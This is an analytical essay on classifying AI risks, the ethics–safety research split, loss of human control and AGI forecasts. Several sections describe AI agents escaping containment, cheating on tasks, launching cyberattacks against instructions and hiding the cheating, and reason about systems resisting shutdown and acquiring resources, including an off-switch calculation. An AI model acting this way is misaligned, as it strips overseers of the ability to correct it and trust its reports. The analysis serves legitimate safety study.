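Risks can be divided into present and future, but the boundary between them moves. In AAAI's 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell observe that some ideas about the future are "no longer futuristic". Five years earlier, they say, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading system with plain-English instructions about what a wise and peaceful person would say. Developers now do this, although Conitzer and Russell call current methods "extremely brittle".

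Old concerns have also grown. One example is the romance scam, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to get money. Scammers can now use AI to change their faces during a live video call. Fraud was a present harm long before this, but anyone who classified it as a known and therefore stable problem would have been badly wrong.

The same risk can also be present for some people and future for others. In evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. AI may therefore already have been reducing job opportunities for young copywriters, while harm to the workforce as a whole was still a forecast that economists disagreed about.

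A future harm is not necessarily speculative, though people often say "future" when they mean "speculative". It can even be easier to measure than a present harm, as when a company announces the date on which it will close a department. Investigators have documented many cases of AI-assisted fraud and sexual abuse, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has good statistics on how common these harms are.

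Classifying a risk as a future one does not settle whether it would be worse to act too early or too late. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, calls this the "evidence dilemma" in the international report. A government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, but waiting may leave people exposed.

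### Ethics and safety as communities

Conitzer and Russell's chapter sorts some examples of risks under "ethics" and "safety", terms it describes as imprecise and overlapping, but it gives no formal taxonomy.

- Keeping a self-driving car from running over pedestrians is a matter of safety, although the decision to deploy such cars also raises ethical concerns.
- Preventing unfair discrimination by risk-assessment algorithms, which score how likely people are to do something such as reoffend, is a matter of ethics. But discrimination can make people unsafe, for instance when police use predictions to decide where to patrol.
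- A recommendation system that gradually manipulates users into believing conspiracy theories involves both.

Conitzer and Russell then treat time as a separate dimension, with both ethics and safety covering present and future problems. They call it "misleading" to assume that ethics researchers study immediate harms, such as discrimination, and safety researchers study future ones, such as the end of humanity. Self-driving cars show that AI can be unsafe today, and building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical as well as dangerous.

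They trace the split back to embarrassment over AI's "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists were sceptical of the field, and many people in machine learning avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

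When AI came into wide use, concern about it mostly divided into two camps. One extrapolated to machines more capable than people and asked whether they might cause mass unemployment and loss of purpose, or escape human control. Such extrapolation clashed with academic caution. The other camp studied immediate harms and found somewhat more support in universities, where it established conferences such as AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and ACM's Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Conitzer and Russell add that the division was never complete, because people from both camps campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons.

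This history explains the division mainly by people's willingness to speculate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a deeper disagreement about what a failure is. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions around a system and the historical inequalities it reproduces. Faced with a biased risk-assessment algorithm, a safety researcher might ask how to make its scores match what the court really wants, but an ethics researcher might ask why the court is scoring people at all. Both are talking about the same present harm, so Conitzer and Russell's point about time doesn't resolve their disagreement.

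Roytburg and Miller also measured the split between ethics and safety research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among researchers with at least two of these papers stayed within one camp, compared with about 50% if two groups of equal size paired up at random. More than 85% of the links between the camps came from 5% of papers.

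But 51% of those repeat authors had worked on both safety and ethics, which is a little hard to reconcile with 83.1% of collaborations staying within one subject. The paper's separate figures for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation has only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the authors who worked on both or assigned each of them to a side, which would make the division look sharper than it is. The 51% probably understates the division, because an author with ten safety papers and a single ethics keyword counts as working on both.

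Conitzer and Russell are right that ethics and safety do not divide neatly by subject or time frame. Researchers do tend to work within one community or the other, though a large group falls in between. The old assumption persists in the chapter's own summary of the AAAI survey, which reports that 55.63% of respondents wanted the two communities to coordinate more and describes them as "short-term ethical concerns" and "long-term speculative research". Three pages earlier, the chapter calls that pairing misleading.

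### Does talk of distant danger divert attention?

Some researchers think putting present and future harms on one list is a mistake. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the pause letter "steers the discourse" toward imagined digital minds and away from harms that companies are causing now. They attributed this to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also argued that inflated descriptions of AI lead people to trust its outputs too readily and to blame machines for what corporations decide. In their view, migrants, gig workers and artists should help decide what happens, rather than academics in the middle of an AI boom deciding alone.

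Roytburg and Miller call the general version of this the "Distraction Argument". It holds that money, talent and attention are limited, so effort spent on unlikely catastrophes can't help people whom existing systems have already harmed, many of them from marginalised groups. Justice for them must wait until someone deals with a speculative danger, which may never happen. In a further version, companies might emphasise extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to draw attention away from current harms. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company gains from the idea that its technology will end humanity, but they concede that a sense of inevitability may prevent any effective response, and that "immediate harms deserve attention".

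There is little evidence on whether the diversion happens. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, so safety had not crowded ethics out of the conferences they sampled. But those conferences included AIES and FAccT, which attract ethics papers, and paper counts don't measure grants or legislators' time. In AAAI's survey, 57.86% of respondents named a lack of resources for AI ethics research as a concern. This is consistent with diversion, but also with both fields being short of money while companies spend heavily on building larger systems.

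The two sides disagree less about remedies than their language suggests. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, to make synthetic media recognisable, and to be accountable for what their systems produce. Someone whose main fear was a future catastrophe could support all of that. Gebru and colleagues also endorsed some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarking. Watermarking addresses synthetic media, which is on their own list of ongoing harms, so their complaint that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" seems too strong. Their demands also answer what Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument", an engineers' complaint that appeals to justice are too vague to implement, because a duty to publish training data is specific.

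FAccT's leaders took a milder position in June 2023. VentureBeat reported that they published their *Statement on AI Harms and Policy* during the FAccT conference in Chicago, a few weeks after the statement on extinction. The FAccT executive committee and more than 250 members of its community eventually signed. They pointed to algorithms that wrongly deny people life-saving healthcare and to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation, and said their research had long anticipated harm from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". They also argued that policymakers already have tools they are not fully using.

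The FAccT statement doesn't dismiss future risks, and its signatories reflect this. They include Gebru, Conitzer, Dietterich and the safety researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger. They could all accept its argument that governments have no reason to delay action on present harms, because years of research support it. This argument claims less than the argument that concern about future risks distracts from present harms, and it is much easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that anyone's attention went to the wrong place.

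### Three hard cases

The schemes disagree most about harms that fit more than one category. Examples include harms from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and from sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. The most recent case concerns AI agents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio described agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating, all against instructions.

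The table places each case where it fits most naturally. The UN row relies on the titles of the panel's seven domains, as Xinhua lists them.

| Scheme | Companion chatbots | Sexual deepfakes | Agents that launch cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI letter's five concerns | No clear place | New tools for bad actors; privacy | No clear place, unless as errors |
| Cause | Systemic risk, or misuse if someone intends to manipulate | Misuse | Malfunction |
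| Time | Present | Present | Future in early 2026, present by September |
| Research community | Both | Mostly ethics | Mostly safety |
| UN panel's domains | Individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Human rights; child safety | Security; reliability |

Companion chatbots are the hardest risk to classify by cause. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under systemic risks, as a threat to people's autonomy, and again in the chapter on misuse, because products that developers have optimised for engagement can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. Most of these cases involve no malicious user. The company may not have intended the dependence either, but a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking has not malfunctioned if its developer wanted long conversations. The UN panel's subject headings avoid this problem because they classify the harm by what people lose, but they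 don't show who should address it.

Sexual deepfakes have a clear cause, since someone chose to make the image, but people disagree about what kind of harm they are. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. An ethics researcher may see discrimination, because the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, while a safety researcher may see a failure of safeguards. Anyone who classifies deepfakes as misinformation will probably propose labels and detection tools, but a girl whose classmates share a fake nude image of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

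The agents' attacks show that a type of harm does not always have its usual cause. Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks under misuse, reasonably assuming that an attacker is a person. In the incidents Bengio described, the systems acted against instructions, so malfunction fits better, though "errors" understates conduct that he said would be criminal in a human. Such conduct also went from a future risk to a present one within months. In February, the international report, using evidence from before December 2025, said that current systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control. The attacks do not necessarily contradict the report, because it defines loss of control as requiring that people have no clear path to regaining control.

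More detailed schemes have headings for more of these risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, has separate entries for the centralisation of power, environmental harm, governance failure and multi-agent risks. The last of these includes collusion and cascading failures among AI systems, and could also cover coordinated attacks by several agents. Even this scheme oddly places the welfare of potentially sentient AI under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", although mistreating such a system would be a wrong done by people rather than a technical fault.

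### What turns on the choice

How a risk is classified affects who has to act on it. If a government treats dependence on companion chatbots as a malfunction, a product-safety regulator can order the company to fix it, and the company can reply that nothing is broken. If the government treats it as a systemic risk, responsibility may go to health and education departments, which can advise parents but cannot redesign the product. Conitzer and Russell ask whether systems aimed at children should be reviewed to ensure that they do no psychological harm. That would put the burden on the developer before release, whatever the cause of the harm.

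A misuse rule would be nearly useless against the agents' cyberattacks. Companies can respond to misuse by banning accounts and reporting criminals to the police, but no criminal customer was involved in these attacks. A rule about malfunctions would at least apply to the developer, although Conitzer and Russell point out that responsibility is difficult to assign when separate groups have built the components of a system.

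Lawmakers also have to decide which harms to address first. In *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, Human Rights Watch (2023) announced in October that it had joined 86 human rights and civil rights organisations in urging Congress to focus on AI's current impacts and consult the communities affected. The following month, governments at Bletchley Park emphasised the risks of frontier AI, including misuse, control and cybersecurity, while also recognising human rights, fairness and privacy. The international report grew out of that meeting. Its narrower 2026 edition lists evidence gaps and policymaking challenges for each risk it covers, but does not offer the same guidance on biased hiring software.

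Research funders face a similar choice. A project on why chatbots flatter vulnerable users could go to a safety programme, because flattery may result from training a system to win approval, or to an ethics programme, because of who gets hurt. If the programmes have separate budgets, each can reasonably expect the other to pay, and the project may go unfunded. A single budget avoids that problem but could allow one camp to take most of the money, which is the concern behind the Distraction Argument. Conitzer and Russell leave open how many of these problems a general method such as alignment could solve, which is the most important technical question here. If better alignment would reduce biased advice, instructions for dangerous chemistry and disobedience by agents, there is a good case for funding it from a single budget. It would do little for the workers who filter a model's outputs,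 since even a perfectly aligned system could have depended on their labour.

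## Loss of human control over AI

Loss of control is the risk that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop AI systems. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), it could happen passively, as people hand over control, or actively, as AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. For example, a bank gives up control passively if it lets software approve loans until no employee remembers how to, while an AI system that disables its own monitoring is actively undermining control.

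AAAI panels examined this risk in 2009 and 2025 and published nearly opposite views of it. AI had changed enormously by 2025, but different people also wrote about control that year, and they explained more of their reasoning. The presidents' letter of 2023 doesn't mention the risk.

### The 2008–2009 panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was AAAI's president, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. He co-chaired it with Bart Selman. The panel had 25 members, including the chairs, and seven of them later sat on the 2025 panel. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who wrote about control in 2025, were not on the 2009 panel.

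Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel was to respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The terms traced these concerns partly to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one until people are far behind. They also mentioned Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote about a coming "singularity", and popular films about machines that escape control. The panel was to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

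Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe the work of three subgroups:

- The subgroup on pace, concerns and control reviewed popular hopes and fears about the long-term results of AI research.
- The subgroup on shorter-term challenges covered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminal or hostile uses of AI.
- The subgroup on ethical and legal issues discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen, and what happens when machines imitate emotions they do not have.

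AAAI's page gives the second subgroup a different title, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". Horvitz and Selman's report gives no estimates of timing, so either the subgroup changed its subject or the report omits that part of its work.

After several months of discussion by email and phone, panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman say they chose the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they also wanted to echo the 1975 meeting's spirit of social responsibility and to write a report as short and clear as the biologists'.

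The chairs limited their comparison between AI and recombinant DNA. The biologists had met urgently, after a sudden advance and a recent moratorium on the research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs did see some reasons for attention, such as growing reliance on automation and the spread of powerful tools to developers outside research. But their main reason for treating AI differently was the pace of its progress, so by their reasoning faster progress would have made the two cases more similar.

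### What the panel concluded, and why

The panel was optimistic about AI in general. Horvitz and Selman report its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The first subgroup thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems. It suggested that researchers tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why scientists were comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term challenges.

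The panelists also agreed on the value of more research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a system means proving that it meets a requirement in every possible situation, while testing checks only some situations. Engineers can prove, for example, that a lift's software always keeps the doors closed between floors, because people wrote its rules and can list the states the lift can be in. Nobody writes the rules inside a neural network, which acquires its behaviour from data. In 2025 Conitzer and Russell were still asking whether formal verification of ethical or safety requirements was possible or "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

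The 2009 document contains very little support for its scepticism. It is an interim report by the two chairs, who say the panel had not yet issued its final one. AAAI's page for the study lists this report, slides from a conference briefing and a *New York Times* article, but no final report. Horvitz and Selman mention a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but don't explain it. Their remark about disappointing progress comes closest, but it concerns when a dangerous machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

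The first subgroup's advice also contains some tension. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. If the idea still needed a definition and its likelihood still needed study, it was premature to have scientists tell the public that the likelihood was low. In the panel's defence, people are often right to dismiss vague predictions without first making them precise, and the judgement of 25 leading researchers is some evidence. But outsiders can't check a judgement given without reasons, or tell which new facts should change it.

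One critic made this complaint on an internet forum after finding nothing from the panel that justified its position. Selman later remarked that many researchers had changed their minds. He signed the 2023 pause letter, which is consistent with that remark, though it isn't clear from his signature which of the letter's reasons he found convincing.

The work of the other two subgroups has held up better. The second warned that future malware might learn about its targets and act secretly, and it wanted defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". It also recommended work on machines that could explain their goals and uncertainties and hand tasks smoothly back to people. The third asked about liability for unforeseen behaviour, which is now a practical question. Both subgroups dealt with control over individual systems, so the panel took that problem seriously, but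 it doubted that control could fail on a large scale.

### The argument in the 2025 report

Conitzer and Russell set out the opposite case in the 2025 AAAI report. They attribute it to the community of researchers who extrapolate from present AI to machines more capable than people. But they call loss of control the "obvious consequence" of building such machines, and they quote Alan Turing's prediction from 1951: "We should have to expect the machines to take control." Their version takes up only a few sentences, which contain four steps:

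1. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly.
2. A capable system pursues the objective it has, even where that differs from what people meant.
3. Almost any objective gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.
4. People would be unable to stop a system that was more capable than they are.

If all four steps are true, a system with the wrong objective has a reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed. No step requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. A person can reject the conclusion by rejecting just one step, so each step needs to be examined separately.

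### Specifying objectives

Conitzer and Russell call the first step the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. For example, a hospital might tell a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list. The system could do so by removing every patient who misses a phone call. If the hospital forbids that, the system may instead give patients inconvenient appointments so that they drop off the list.

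An obvious objection is that language models understand ordinary requests. A current chatbot would almost certainly recognise that the hospital wants to treat its patients, not lose them. As Conitzer and Russell acknowledge, developers can steer models with plain English and no longer have to reduce every wish to a formula.

An AI system can understand what people want without aiming to provide it, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and if the people or programs that give the scores can be fooled, a system may learn to fool them. Conitzer and Russell raise a subtler version of the problem when they ask how to prevent AI systems from manipulating people's interests "to make them easier to satisfy". A tutoring program scored on student satisfaction could raise its score by teaching more effectively or by gradually persuading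 students to expect less.

A second objection is that people have always set bad targets, for employees and companies as well as for software, and have corrected them when the results looked wrong. This is true, so the first step is alarming only if the later steps are right and correction stops working.

### Pursuing objectives

The second step assumes that a capable system has an objective. A language model may instead have many habits, some inconsistent with each other, that different prompts bring out. Such a system could do harm, but it would have no stable aim to protect from interference.

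The usual reply is that companies train AI agents to work around obstacles because customers won't pay much for one that gives up at the first error message. This makes the second step plausible for the length of a task, which might be an hour or a week. It doesn't show that a system would pursue a single aim for years, through thousands of unrelated jobs. Persistence within one task is enough for an agent to cause a serious accident, but a lasting takeover would probably require an aim that persists across many tasks.

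Russell's own research suggests weakening this step by building systems that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot calculates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The owner knows which is the case and will switch the robot off if the action is bad.

| The robot's choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
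| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Propose the action and leave the off switch alone | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Even without a separate rule about obedience, the robot does best by leaving the owner in charge, because its uncertainty makes the owner's judgement valuable.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking. If the owner also wrongly blocks one good action in ten, asking is worth 9 and acting alone is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to get round the off switch. The method therefore works only if the machine stays uncertain and people's judgement is fairly reliable. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a language model, since developers do not program such a model by writing down a calculation like this one.

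### Self-preservation and resources

The third step depends on survival being a means to an end. A machine told to deliver parcels can't deliver them after someone has switched it off, whether or not it fears anything. This step is the least intuitive because people tend to think of survival as an instinct, based on a fear of death that evolution gave animals and nobody has given computers.

A toy calculation makes the point more general. Suppose a system can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it reach any of nine others. If we know nothing about its objective, we might treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be the one that best meets it. There is then a 90% chance that the system does best by staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance would be 99%. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, because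 they also increase the number of outcomes the system can reach.

Conitzer and Russell go further and call self-preservation and resource acquisition "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". This is too strong, because the reasoning supports only the claim that survival and resources are useful for many objectives in many situations. A program whose objective is to finish a calculation and shut down by midnight gains nothing by running until morning. An agent that has to book one flight gains almost nothing from a second data centre, and it might lose a good deal if trying to get one alerted its owner.

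Critics can also object to the counting. Developers do not choose objectives at random, so "nine in ten" is not a forecast of how real systems will behave. Developers could aim for the one case in ten in which the system accepts being switched off, but they would have to achieve this reliably, and the first step of the argument gives reasons to doubt that they can.

A system must also know that an off switch exists and have some way of affecting it. A chess program has neither, however well it plays. An agent with access to its company's computers may have both, so this condition is more likely to be met as companies give agents more access. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, by 2025 there was already evidence of AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common outside those scenarios.

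Some experts who doubt the danger may never have considered this step. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different objectives lead to the same intermediate goals. This weakens any argument that relies on the doubts of AI experts in general, though it doesn't show that the idea is correct.

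### Stopping a more capable system

Conitzer and Russell give no separate argument for the fourth step, writing only that we "would be unable to prevent" misaligned systems from pursuing their objectives. A sceptic can answer that even very intelligent systems may lack the power to overcome human control, because they depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance.

The prisoner comparison is weaker for a system that thousands of businesses use every day. If hospitals and payment networks depended on it, switching it off would do immediate harm, and officials might hesitate even with good evidence that something was wrong. That would be passive loss of control, which would not require the system to outwit anybody. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be even harder to stop, because people would first have to find the copies.

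Another possible answer is to use AI to supervise other AI. In nested oversight, a less capable system that people trust monitors a somewhat more capable one, which monitors a third, and so on. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a research programme at MIT for measuring how reliable this would be. Each link in the chain would have to be very reliable. If three links each have a 90% chance of holding, and they fail independently, the whole chain has only about a 73% chance of holding. At 99% per link, the figure is about 97%, which might be acceptable for a payroll system but not for a system that could permanently escape human control.

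The fourth step therefore most needs support, but it is hard to test safely because a decisive test would require people to actually lose control of a system. Conitzer and Russell's conclusion that misaligned objectives are "very likely" can be right even if people prove quite good at containing the systems that have them. Still, readers can examine their reasoning, which was not possible with the 2009 panel's reassurances.

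### Opinion on a halt

In AAAI's 2025 survey, 70% of respondents opposed a pause, but press reports describe the proposed pause differently. The Decoder describes a pause until safety mechanisms are in place, and RTInsights describes a halt to AGI research until there are methods for "fully controlling these systems".

The two versions set very different conditions. A safety mechanism could be a good set of tests and a working off switch, which developers might produce in a few years. Engineers don't achieve full control even over aircraft, so a halt that required it could last indefinitely. If RTInsights has the wording right, the 70% rejected an extreme proposal, which even a respondent who wanted strict safety rules might well have opposed.

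In a separate survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) reported in April, four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. These results are compatible with the AAAI survey, since researchers can favor slower development without wanting to halt it.

Members of the US public seem more willing than researchers to stop development. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted the development of superhuman AI banned outright or suspended until the technology is proven safe, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The institute campaigns for such a ban, and it asked about superhuman AI, which is more frightening than AGI. Researchers and the public may differ, but comparing these two polls can't show by how much.

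Researchers' estimates of the probability of a disaster depend partly on how the question is worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of questions in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. It also objects that some of the group's funders promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a pessimistic view of advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the "overall comfort" that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009.

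### The agent incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had breached outside computer systems against instructions while working on tasks people had given them, and had hidden their cheating. The same month, Veiga reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, that warnings from the AI industry had revived the debate about whether advanced models could escape human control. The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was among those suggesting that the industry slow down.

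The incidents support the first two steps of Conitzer and Russell's argument. The developers wanted their agents to complete tasks within certain limits, but the agents exceeded those limits in trying to complete the tasks. The instructions stated the limits, so the agents had at least minimal knowledge of them. It is therefore hard to attribute their behavior to a simple misunderstanding, and the objection that language models know what people mean is much weaker.

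The support for the third step is weaker. Breaking into another system to get what a task requires is a small example of acquiring resources, but an agent can do that without aiming to survive or gain power if its training rewarded finished tasks and rarely punished the methods. One way to separate the two explanations is to see what the agent does when an operator cancels the task. An agent that breaks rules only to finish its current job should stop, while an agent with a lasting aim would try to continue or would pursue the same aim during unrelated work. A lasting aim would be much more serious, but a break-in during a single task cannot establish that an agent has one.

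These breaches give almost no support to the fourth step, because people discovered them and could describe them. The hidden cheating is still a reason for caution, because investigators know only about the cases in which concealment failed.

*The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between capabilities and propensities. Its list of capabilities that could undermine control includes autonomous planning, evading oversight and conducting cyberattacks, and the 2026 agents displayed all three. Propensity means how often and why systems use such capabilities against their developers' wishes. A list of incidents isn't enough to work out how often this happens, because we also need to know how many times agents ran without incident. Suppose investigators find 20 breaches. If the agents had carried out 20,000 tasks, that would be one breach per thousand, and no sensible company would keep using them.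 Over 20 million tasks, the rate would be one per million, but a company that ran 10 million tasks a day should still expect about ten breaches daily. Attacks on people's systems could therefore become routine even if each agent rarely carried one out.

The incidents count against the 2009 panel's advice to the public, though they do not strictly refute the panel, which doubted only that control would be lost on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman had expected "people, organizations, and hostile governments" to turn AI to malicious purposes, but in these cases no person had told the agents to attack anyone. Officials who accepted the panel's reassurance would have had little reason to prepare for that. They would have been better prepared if they had followed its other recommendation and funded research on verifying how complex systems behave.

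AI100, a successor to the 2009 study, returned to the subject in November 2026. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces the project back to the AAAI panel. AI100 began in 2014, is based at Stanford University and appoints a group of experts every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who also sat on AAAI's 2025 panel, chaired the latest group of 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

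One of the main conclusions of Wooldridge's AI100 group is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The group also names cybersecurity as an area where powerful AI systems might cause real-world harm. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman had linked fears about losing control of robots to "popular novels and movies". Wooldridge's group does not claim that a large-scale loss of control is likely, and it speaks for AI100, not AAAI. But it does not repeat the earlier panel's reassurance to the public, and it adds that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026.

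## Forecasts of artificial general intelligence and the pace of progress

How soon a professional body expects AGI affects which risks it treats as urgent. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman considered AI less urgent than recombinant DNA, mainly because AI was progressing slowly. AAAI's 2025 report has a chapter on AGI and another on the gap between AI's reputation and its abilities. Journalists treated one survey result from the AGI chapter as something like a forecast, although the published result includes no date.

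### Why pace matters

Suppose researchers need ten years to develop a reliable way of controlling AGI. If AGI is thirty years away, they could start in twenty years and still be ready. If it is eight years away, they should have started two years ago. Other risks don't depend on when AGI arrives. For example, a biased hiring program harms applicants even if AGI is never developed.

A median forecast for AGI is a poor guide to when to start preparing for it. Two people could both give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2047, while one gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other gives it 25%. The second person has a much stronger reason to prepare soon. A professional body that says only that AGI is probably not close leaves out the chance that it arrives early, which readers need to know.

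In 2025, a Brookings article on whether AI's existential risks are real observed that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and cited the AAAI report on researchers' doubts that the dominant methods would produce AGI. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AGI was "probably three to five years away", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that he was "now confident we know how to build AGI".

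Both sides had a stake in the debate. Hassabis and Altman run companies that gain from optimism about AI, and many of the academics who doubted them had spent their careers on methods that the companies were not using.

### What the AGI chapter reported

AAAI's chapter on AGI offers no formal definition against which to test a forecast and, according to The Decoder, reports that the field has neither such a definition nor an agreed test for AGI. The chapter's contributors had themselves used the term in different ways. AAAI lists Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research as additional contributors. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on possible routes to AGI, Norvig and a colleague, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, wrote in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI.

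The term's meaning has also narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, it once covered anything a person could do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, many people in the field limited it to tasks done at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. Respondents to AAAI's survey may therefore have had different systems in mind, since the oldest meaning requires a capable robot and the newest requires only very good software.

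The Decoder lists the abilities that the report found missing in early 2025:

- Long-term planning.
- Continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has ended. An employee who hears once that a customer hates phone calls will remember it, but a model that cannot update itself needs a reminder each time.
- Episodic memory, or a structured record of particular events.
- Causal reasoning, which includes knowing what would happen if something changed. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain.
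- Interaction with the physical world.

In AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, Alan Mackworth connects embodiment to causal reasoning. He argues that an agent that only watches the world typically learns which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. He adds that a body is a sufficient basis for learning about causes but "not strictly necessary".

O'Donovan and colleagues quote the survey as finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The passage they quote doesn't give the number of people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people. That is probably far too many, because only 31% to 55% of respondents answered the questions on embodied AI, perception and reasoning.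 If the share for AGI was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered, and about 110 to 200 of them were sceptical.

Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" in the question with large language models. The original phrase is broader and could include image models, game-playing systems and robots that learn by trial and error.

### Four claims that the 76% can seem to support

People have used the result as evidence for at least four claims about AGI, and it supports only one of them directly.

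| Claim | Does the 76% support it? |
|---|---|
| Scaling alone will not produce AGI | Yes, as a probability and not a certainty |
| Current methods with additions will not produce AGI | No, unless "current approaches" already includes the additions |
| AGI is far off | No, because the result has no date |
| AGI is impossible | No |

Whether scaling alone will produce AGI is a separate question from whether, or when, AGI will be built. A hypothetical respondent might give a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI, a 50% chance that current methods will do so with additions such as better memory, a 20% chance that it will take a wholly new method, and a 10% chance that nobody will ever build it. She would tick "unlikely" in the survey, even though she thinks AGI is 90% likely. Her colleague might tick "likely" because he believes scaling will work, but only after sixty years of building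 power stations and chip factories.

*Position* takes a view much like hers, arguing that enlarging a single model brings smaller and smaller improvements but that systems of AI agents could overcome this limit. It therefore accepts the first claim in the table and rejects the second.

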